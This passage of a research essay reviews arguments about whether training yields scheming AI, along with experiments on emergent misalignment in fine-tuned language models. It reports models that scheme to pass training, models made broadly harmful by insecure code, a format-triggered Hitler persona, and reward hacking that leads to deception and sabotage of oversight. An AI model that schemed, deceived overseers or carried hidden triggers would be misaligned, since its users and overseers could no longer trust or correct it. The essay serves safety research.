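and only the goal differs between them. He counts essentially one Christ, because only one goal will do. There are more Luthers, because there are several ways to point to the same text. There are far more Pascals, because almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to behave well until training is over. Training could therefore pick whichever of those goals is simplest.

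The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a system like Pascal a schemer and asks how much complexity its simpler goal could save. He measures an algorithm's complexity by the number of parameters (weights) a network uses for it, because the network can use parameters saved there to improve performance elsewhere. He also warns against calling a hypothesis simple merely because it is probable, which would make "training prefers simple systems" true by definition and useless for prediction.

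His first estimate leaves out pointers. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, with a million parameters for each. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network's capacity.

But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, since it has to understand what its trainers want in order to act accordingly. The comparison should therefore count only the extra parameters needed to use a concept as a goal once the network has it. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may take more parameters to represent, but it isn't obvious that a network that already has both concepts needs more parameters to pursue *wabi-sabi* than to pursue pleasure.

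If a network kept its concepts in something like a numbered list, with simpler ones nearer the top, it could specify a goal by its number. Carlsmith imagines the designers' goal at place 12,634, reward at place 35,364 and some goals suitable for a schemer among the first hundred. Written in binary, those numbers take 14 bits, 16 bits and at most 7 bits. A schemer's goal that takes 7 bits needs only 7 fewer than the designers' goal, which needs 2 fewer than reward.

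Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Even if a network had 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, it could number them all with 50 bits each. At one parameter per bit, a pointer to an intended goal of average complexity would need at most about 50 more parameters than a pointer to the simplest goal. That is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. He calls the argument an intuition pump and expects the details to be tricky.

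Fifty parameters are a negligible share of a large network's capacity, but the same 50 bits could matter a great deal if training works like a preference for short programs. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this preference in small networks with random weights. If each extra bit halved a goal's probability, a goal that needed 50 more bits would be about 10^15 times less likely. Nobody has measured which of these comparisons better describes goals in a large network.

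Normally, a few examples that distinguish between the goals would overcome such an advantage. In the two-part code, each confident wrong answer adds about 6.6 bits, so eight would outweigh a 50-bit lead. But a successful schemer gives no wrong answers in training, so these examples would not correct its goal.

Carlsmith has other reasons to doubt the simplicity argument. A schemer also has to reason about when to behave well and when to stop doing so, which may take parameters that an honest system doesn't need. And if training picked the simplest long-term goal regardless of how it got there, it might produce a system that wants to maximise hydrogen after being trained on gold coins, which Carlsmith finds hard to believe. Someone could reply that goals are simpler to adopt if they were prominent in training, but that would also make the designers' goal and reward simpler to adopt.

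Hubinger's conclusion also depends on the kind of training. In later work with other researchers, he suggested that the goal "minimise next-token prediction error" may be about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. Partly for this reason, he is less worried about scheming arising from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, than from the training that follows. Carlsmith says he is confused about why predicting text should be a simpler goal than getting reward.

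### Does counting goals prove too much?

Carlsmith also discusses the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because many goals would make a system scheme, while few would make it do well in training without scheming. This argument doesn't mention simplicity. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise.

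Their example is four-digit addition. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions from pairs to sums, a number with more than 430 million digits. Ruling out the functions that don't fit 992 training sums shortens that number by only about 4,000 digits. Nearly all of the remaining functions get most other sums wrong, but networks trained on those 992 sums generalise to new ones. Counting also suggests that larger networks, which can express more functions, should generalise worse, but they usually generalise better.

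Networks can express functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, so a limit on what they can express doesn't explain why ordinary training avoids such functions. Belrose and Pope support this with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-back data. The resulting networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but were right less than 53% of the time on new examples, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though the bad solutions were often close to the good one in the space of weights.

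Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities if nothing favours one over another. The probabilities then depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a 50% chance.

They also doubt that AI systems have a separate slot for a goal. They imagine a hospital program that asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the program has enough plans to choose from, they expect it to pick odd ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail anyone to prevent lawsuits, although a low risk of lawsuits is the goal written into the program. On their view, an AI system learns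 habits of behaviour, and a goal is a convenient summary of those habits. Belrose later explained that this part of the essay is a fallback for readers who still accept some form of the principle of indifference.

This view makes the problem look easier, because training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. Belrose and Pope compare it with the puzzle of whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, which makes no practical difference while nearly all the dots are flies. But the third premise also covers inputs unlike the training examples, and a summary of past behaviour may not be enough to tell what a system will do on those inputs.

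### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied that the comparison with overfitting counts the wrong things, because it treats a straight line as one possibility and each way of memorising some points on the line as another. But many programs draw the same line, such as the shortest one with added comments or other code that does nothing.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what difference this makes. Consider all programs of exactly 100 bits, and suppose that a line takes 20 bits to specify and a memorised list of points takes 60:

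| Behaviour | Bits fixed | Bits left free | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line everywhere | 20 | 80 | 2^80 |
| The memorised points, and anything elsewhere | 60 | 40 | 2^40 |

There are about a trillion times as many line programs as memorising programs, even though the line programs all compute the same function and the memorising programs may compute up to 2^40 different ones. A short specification leaves more bits free, so counting programs predicts generalisation.

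Steven Byrnes applied the same idea to goals in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. He wrote that "the goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", but it leaves a blank, and whatever happens to fill the blank becomes the goal. He sees the simplicity argument and the counting argument as two ways of making the same point.

The invented numbers extend to his case. Suppose that naming the intended goal fixes 50 bits, that a schemer can leave those bits free, and that scheming needs *E* bits of extra machinery. The ratio of schemers to intended systems is then 2^(50 − *E*) to 1. The odds are about a million to one in favour of a schemer if *E* = 30, and about a million to one against if *E* = 70. The size of *E*, which nobody knows, therefore matters as much as the number of goals.

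Byrnes thinks *E* is small for the systems people worry about, because anyone who imagines a powerful general AI has already assumed it can plan ahead and deceive, so scheming takes little further machinery. He accepts that deception takes computing time, since a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, but he suspects this matters very little. Zack M. Davis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, had praised the essay's comparison with overfitting. After reading Byrnes, he lowered his rating from +9 to +1 and explained that he had been assuming a preference for fast computations as well as short ones.

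Defenders of the essay replied to Hubinger that giving more weight to short programs is a substantive assumption, so it shouldn't be defended as treating all possibilities alike. Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from treating every bit of a program as a fair coin flip. The defenders also saw no reason to expect conclusions about ideal programs to hold for neural networks.

Belrose and Pope prefer evidence about the biases of real networks, which they think counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply at a subtle sign that it could escape. Scheming also seems to need long chains of reasoning, which they think would be hard for networks that behave like collections of shallow networks. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps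 0.1% or less. That seems too confident, because it relies on two general tendencies that they didn't test on scheming.

They also offer a parody of the simplicity argument. A network that overfits could give the same constant answer to everything outside the training set, which sounds simpler than generalising. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a constant doesn't seem simple at all. He appears to be right, because such a rule also has to specify where the training data end, much as the definition of "grue" has to include a date.

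Carlsmith's defence of counting is more modest than Hubinger's. Suppose a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all we know about Bob is that he ate out there on Saturday. It is reasonable to guess that he ate Chinese food. If Bob went golfing last week in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, counting would have given the wrong answer, but that is little evidence about his taste in food. Similarly, learning that networks don't overfit should reduce the worry about scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also prevents scheming. The obvious candidate is a preference for simplicity, but it is disputed whether that preference works against schemers.

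*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) returns to the problem of dividing up possibilities with a classic puzzle about the chance that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The chance is 1/3 if the two endpoints are random, 1/2 if the chord crosses a random radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. The post concludes that counting possible goals gives weak evidence at best, and that people should study the process that selects goals.

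A commenter answered that friendly systems would be a tiny fraction of all capable ones on almost any way of counting, unless someone built specific information about people into the count. The post's author replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution repeatedly produces legs. The author says we don't know whether training can select as reliably for systems that are safe for people.

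### The exchange over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Soares's *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025) announced *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Yudkowsky wrote to persuade the general public that superhuman AI would be fatal. In the online discussion of the book, Davis argued with Duncan Sabien and another MIRI staff member about whether the number of possible systems is a good explanation of the danger. Davis agrees that the situation is terrifying, so they disagreed only about the argument.

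Sabien illustrated the argument with drawings in which a few lines stand for the tests that a system must pass. Many different shapes fit between the lines, and few of them look like what the developers had in mind. He used tigers to answer the objection that training would favour the simplest shape. Tigers evolved bright orange coats, which hide them from prey that can't easily tell orange from green but are conspicuous to anyone with better colour vision. Sabien likewise expects training to shape AI systems only in the respects that developers know how to test.

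Davis objected that simplicity has to be considered from the start. Many weight settings compute the same simple function, so training tends to find a simple function that fits the data, even though the network could express astronomically many others. The CoinRun results partly support him. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of the levels, the agent could have learned a bizarre rule that happened to fit those levels too, but it mostly learned to go for the coin. Davis argued that anyone who expects misalignment has to explain why the simplest function would be a misaligned one.

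Sabien accepted that the bias is real but didn't think it was strong enough to remove the problem. He also thought that the only reasonable starting assumption is that developers don't know how to choose the right data, and that anyone who claims otherwise has to prove it. His colleague argued that the original point still applies among simple functions, because many different ones could fit the data that developers actually choose. Some would look strange to people because they follow regularities that nobody noticed. The research Davis cited might show that networks are efficient, but not that they would be "nice".

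Davis replied that an argument can be bad even if its premises and conclusion are true. He also disputed the book's suggestion that training a system twice could produce different preferences. Researchers have found that separate training runs often end at solutions connected by a path of low loss, and that networks trained on different data can learn compatible internal representations. He added that if outcomes bore no predictable relation to the data, it would be hard to explain why companies can train useful assistants.

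The grammar experiments suggest a position between these two. In Qin and colleagues' runs on mixed data, the random seed alone could determine the outcome, but the choice was between two short rules rather than among countless strange ones.

### Which simple goal the data select

By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed that training is not a random draw from all the systems that would pass the tests, and that a preference for simplicity doesn't by itself make the result safe. They had not settled whether developers can tell which simple goal their data select.

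Davis thinks one can get a good idea of human values by looking at the data. A language model trained on internet text produces more text like it. Later training adjusts the model towards answers that people rate highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. On this account, developers can train on text that already reflects human values instead of listing those values in full, so they don't risk leaving out one such as boredom.

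Davis himself brought up a good counterexample from image recognition. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that tiny changes to an image can mislead a classifier because it uses patterns that do predict the label but mean nothing to people. Someone who looked at the training images would have seen cats and dogs, and would not have guessed that a classifier trained on them would also learn those patterns. Davis's opponent meant much the same thing by regularities that nobody noticed.

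Inspecting the data also gets harder as AI systems produce more of it. Davis expects his reassurance to fail once AI systems train other AI systems on generated data faster than people can check it, or once rewards shape behaviour more than human text does. His opponent replied that most companies already plan to work this way.

Whether better data would be enough depends partly on whether scheming is realistic. Byrnes accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of catastrophe if something else rules scheming out, and he notes that the CoinRun agents were nowhere near capable of scheming. For systems like those, a developer who discovers a proxy can add training examples on which the proxy fails. But a system that understood its training and had a different goal would answer those examples correctly too.

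## Broad generalisation in fine-tuned language models

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments started from random weights and learned only from their training data. AI companies instead build assistants by fine-tuning a pretrained network, which means continuing its training on a much smaller set of examples. A pretrained network can already write code, imitate many kinds of people and discuss honesty, so some researchers hope that a little extra information could be enough to specify the intended goal.

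Rules of very different scope can fit the same narrow fine-tuning data. Suppose every example shows an assistant giving bad advice about car repairs. "Give bad advice about cars" fits the data, and so do "give bad advice" and "act like someone who wants to harm people". Only questions on other subjects could distinguish these rules.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with programming and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The user hasn't asked for the flaw, and the assistant doesn't mention it. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

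Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was coherent and scored below 30 for alignment. On eight selected questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 20% of the answers were misaligned. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. So the model still behaved normally most of the time, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions.

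*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reproduced the result and extended it to models fine-tuned on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions per field. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not cause misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

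Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so they take this result as a sign that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

Models differ greatly in how susceptible they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out test items from the same field as the training data. They scored the increase in misbehaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Controls trained on good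 answers to the same prompts stayed near zero.

Both extreme results are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, and a loss of ability can make a model look less honest. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left much of the model unchanged. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

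### The same code, requested for teaching

Betley and colleagues trained two kinds of control model. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as a course on computer security. Neither control misbehaved broadly on the standard questions.

The teaching control matters most because both groups of models learned to write the same flawed programs, so the code alone can't explain why they behaved differently. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference comes from what the answers imply about the assistant. Someone who slips a flaw into a program without being asked is probably malicious, but a helpful assistant would write flawed code for a teacher who needs examples. The rule "be helpful" therefore fits the teaching data but not the original data, even though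 the answers are identical.

Two later results weaken the evidence from this control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) wrapped the standard questions in text that mentioned materials for a class and a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers to the wrapped questions 7.1% of the time on average, but almost never to the plain ones. For GPT-4o, the rate on the wrapped questions was only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code had rates near zero with or without the wrapper.

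Nadaf could not reproduce the original contrast on a smaller model with 14 billion weights. After 375 training steps, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases, and those trained on the teaching data in 4.5 to 8.0%. The first training step did raise the probability of prepared misaligned answers more for the insecure code than for the same code with a teaching request. But that difference was only about 7% of the increase common to both, and a first step on ordinary chat raised the probability even more. The contrast seems real in GPT-4o, but it may not hold for every model.

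### Harmless facts and rewarded cheating

Harmless training data can produce broad misbehaviour. In one experiment from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for the favourite composer. Each answer is innocent by itself. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format, and the researchers mixed in 3,000 ordinary examples without it. The resulting model called itself ChatGPT and behaved well in normal use, but when asked for the unusual format, it took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training. When asked for that format, their models gave Hitler's name in 31% of answers to "What is your name?" and misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions.

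A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why Hitler's identity might be a simpler rule than a list of the 90 answers. Suppose that before fine-tuning each answer takes 5 bits to state, so memorising all 90 takes 450 bits. Picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits. If knowing the person reduces each answer to 1 bit, the total is 20 + 90 = 110 bits. This saving depends on the model already knowing Hitler's biography. For a network with random weights, the description would have to include the biography too, which would make it longer than the list of answers.

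The 3,000 ordinary examples also explain why the model adopted the identity only in that format. A model that always answered as Hitler would get those examples wrong. Restricting the identity to one format takes a few extra bits to specify but fits both parts of the data.

Models that learn to cheat for reward on coding tasks can also start to misbehave in other settings. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported this in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Dubiński and colleagues, further safety training on conversations removed the misbehaviour from tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model acted as an agent.

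Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got a milder result. A model they trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their main misalignment test, though it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. So learning to exploit a proxy reward, as in the earlier examples of answer length and flattery, doesn't always lead to the same broad change. The result also depends on the test, since a model can pass questions about robbing banks and still deceive the people supervising it.

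### Inoculation prompting

The teaching control led to a practical technique called inoculation prompting. Developers leave the unwanted answers in the training data but add an instruction that asks for them, then remove the instruction when they use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answered ordinary questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model stopped using capitals but still often answered in Spanish.

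The proposed explanation is that training changes a model less when the answer is less surprising. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction to speak Spanish and 0.9 with it. The instruction cuts the loss on that word from about 4.6 to 0.1, so gradient descent can lower it only slightly more by making the model speak Spanish in general. The capital letters are still surprising, so training still pushes the model to produce them.

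The same method worked on insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour, though the trained model still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent. A more specific prompt about subtle errors in code also worked, but a similar-looking prompt that mentioned code and not errors did not, so the effect depends on the instruction's meaning.

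In the most direct test of the explanation, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model an invented association, that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. In a second round of training, the prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with Alice, who writes in capitals. What a prompt can explain away seems to depend on what the model has already learned, but the method is not reliable enough to make that a firm rule.

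Unlike adding disambiguating examples, adding the instruction leaves the answers unchanged, and none of them shows the model behaving well in a new situation. The instruction makes another rule fit the answers, because a model that follows instructions would also give them when told to.

Training with an added instruction can also make the behaviour conditional on that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the Hitler data after adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of ten models then mostly stopped claiming to be Hitler without the instruction. With it, they gave his name almost every time, far more often than models trained without it. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could make them claim to be Hitler again. The models had evidently connected the behaviour to some of the instruction's words or its general form, so an instruction's meaning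 does not predict whether it will trigger the behaviour.

Training closer to ordinary practice reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers it had written itself, the original instruction triggered misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. These effects may partly explain why Anthropic's researchers reported that inoculation cut misaligned generalisation by 75 to 90% in their reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own answers and reason before giving them. But they tested the models without the training instruction, so their figures don't measure how often that instruction triggers misaligned answers.

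### A stored trait or shared features

Researchers disagree about why the behaviour spreads. On one account, pretraining has already given the model a representation of a broad trait, such as being malicious, and strengthening it is an easy way to fit the bad examples. *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (June 2026) proposes instead that the behaviour spreads through features that training prompts share with test prompts.

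Wang and colleagues looked for the trait inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks a model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice and tested what each one did. The most important one responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, which was too little for any misalignment to appear in the tests.

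These features came from comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Nadaf instead identified directions in the 14-billion-weight model's internal values before fine-tuning it on anything harmful. He ran the model on identical answers, with the speaker described as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how the internal values differed. When he removed those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the identified directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

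That is good evidence that fine-tuning uses something the model already has. But removing the directions also eliminated the narrow bad advice that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so the experiment doesn't show that broad misbehaviour has a separate cause that developers could remove while keeping the narrow behaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models misbehaved more on prompts that were closer to the training data. The study ran 822 user prompts through models before fine-tuning and measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between this distance and misbehaviour after fine-tuning averaged −0.73. If fine-tuning simply switched on a general trait, the models should misbehave about equally on all prompts that allow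 it. In a related test, models that were instead following an instruction to be evil showed no consistent relation between distance and misbehaviour.

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code and insecure code into advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Because they controlled the format, this is stronger evidence than the correlation, although the rewriting may also have changed how natural or malicious the answers seemed.

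They then tested whether different datasets strengthen the same trait. In one model, the internal directions associated with misalignment were very similar for bad medical and bad financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medical model reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure code direction raised the rate to 15.3%. A single evil trait shared by all the datasets would not produce that result.

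Shared features still don't explain everything. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model behaved well on ordinary questions. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, while the matching question about a road trip produced no misaligned answers. The shared theme of the sea explains where the model misbehaves, but not why its misbehaviour went beyond poisoned recipes.

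Distance also failed to predict how much small changes to a prompt would affect the behaviour of Li and colleagues' models. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a prompt hardly affects its meaning, but it changed how badly the models behaved. A direction fitted to the models' earlier misbehaviour predicted these changes better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75.

The two accounts therefore combine fairly well. Traits learned in pretraining would determine what kind of behaviour spreads, and shared features would determine which prompts bring it out. The teaching control doesn't distinguish between them. It may have prevented broad misbehaviour because the request removed any sign of malice, or because the model associated the behaviour with phrases about teaching that the standard questions lack. The 7.1% that Dubiński and colleagues measured after adding such phrases supports the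 second explanation for GPT-4.1, but the 0.3% for GPT-4o gives it little support. As Domingues and colleagues note, researchers have tested the rival accounts on different models and data, so the dispute remains open.

### Good behaviour spreads too

Broad generalisation also helps developers. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5% after 35 training steps. Although the health advice included no instruction to stop recommending crimes, training on good answers in this narrow field improved the model's behaviour in others, much as training on bad answers had worsened it.

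After 180 steps of repair, some kinds of misbehaviour on a wider set of tests had not returned to their original level. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Unrelated good examples apparently suppress the broad trait better than they undo the original training to write insecure code.

Another method makes good behaviour spread to prompts that permit bad behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues (2026), whose work Dubiński and colleagues describe, first collect answers to prompts that discourage misbehaviour. They then train the model on those answers paired with prompts that allow it. The model learns to resist misbehaviour even when its instructions don't require it to. This is the reverse of inoculation, which pairs bad answers with prompts that permit them so that the bad behaviour doesn't spread to other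 prompts.

Cues from the bad data can still reveal what a repair has missed. The table shows misaligned answers from GPT-4o. The first row is the original experiment, and the others come from Dubiński and colleagues, who used an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string as the cue:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary questions | With a coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 20% | 65% |
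| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near 0% | 0.4% |

Mixing good conversations into the training data mostly confined the misbehaviour to prompts that looked like code. As with the Hitler examples, a conditional rule fits mixed data better than a rule of always behaving well or always behaving badly. Training on good conversations after the insecure code worked much better. With the code-like cue, the model still misbehaved 0.4% of the time, which is small but about ten times the rate without the cue. A developer who doesn't know what was wrong with the training data would not know which cue to try.

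OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o to be a helpful assistant, so the corrective examples in these repairs may have restored an earlier disposition instead of creating a new one. The repairs don't show that a few hundred good examples would give a model good values if earlier training had not.

### Simplicity relative to a pretrained model

A general shift towards malice may require less change to a network's weights than a shift that applies only to code, because the narrower shift also needs something that recognises code and limits the change to it. In English, though, the behaviour that the narrow data require has a short description, "behave as before, but write insecure code". If training followed that description, emergent misalignment would not occur.

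Several results suggest that the broad change is small. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a rank-one update to a single table of weights can produce it. Such an update is the product of two lists of numbers, so for a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns it has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model learns the broad solution more readily than one restricted to the task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports training runs with different learning schedules on one narrow dataset. None of the strong runs behaved better in general while fitting the training data equally well.

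However, the broad solution isn't simple by every measure. If a simple solution is one that lies in a broad low-loss region, the pretrained model's loss should change slowly along the directions that produce misalignment. Nadaf found no such flat direction. Along a related set of directions in the weights, the loss curved about seven times as sharply as along random ones. The measurement was taken before fine-tuning, so it doesn't settle how broad the region is where training ends, but it doesn't support an explanation based on breadth.

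Which general rule a model can learn with only a small change therefore depends on what it learned in pretraining. A small change may be enough to make a capable model more honest, or more malicious, in every field. The same bias towards the broad rule applies in both cases, and the data and their context determine the direction. Clean labels help, but the Hitler experiment shows that developers can't judge the result by checking the examples one at a time.

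None of this is grokking, which takes long training on examples the network already fits. A model has many general abilities before fine-tuning begins, and it often sees each fine-tuning example only once. In Nadaf's runs, the first training step predicted which test questions would move furthest towards misaligned answers, and that relation was as strong after 20 steps as after 375. Tan and colleagues mention "grokking-like phenomena" as one possible reason why models generalise broadly by default, but they did not test it.
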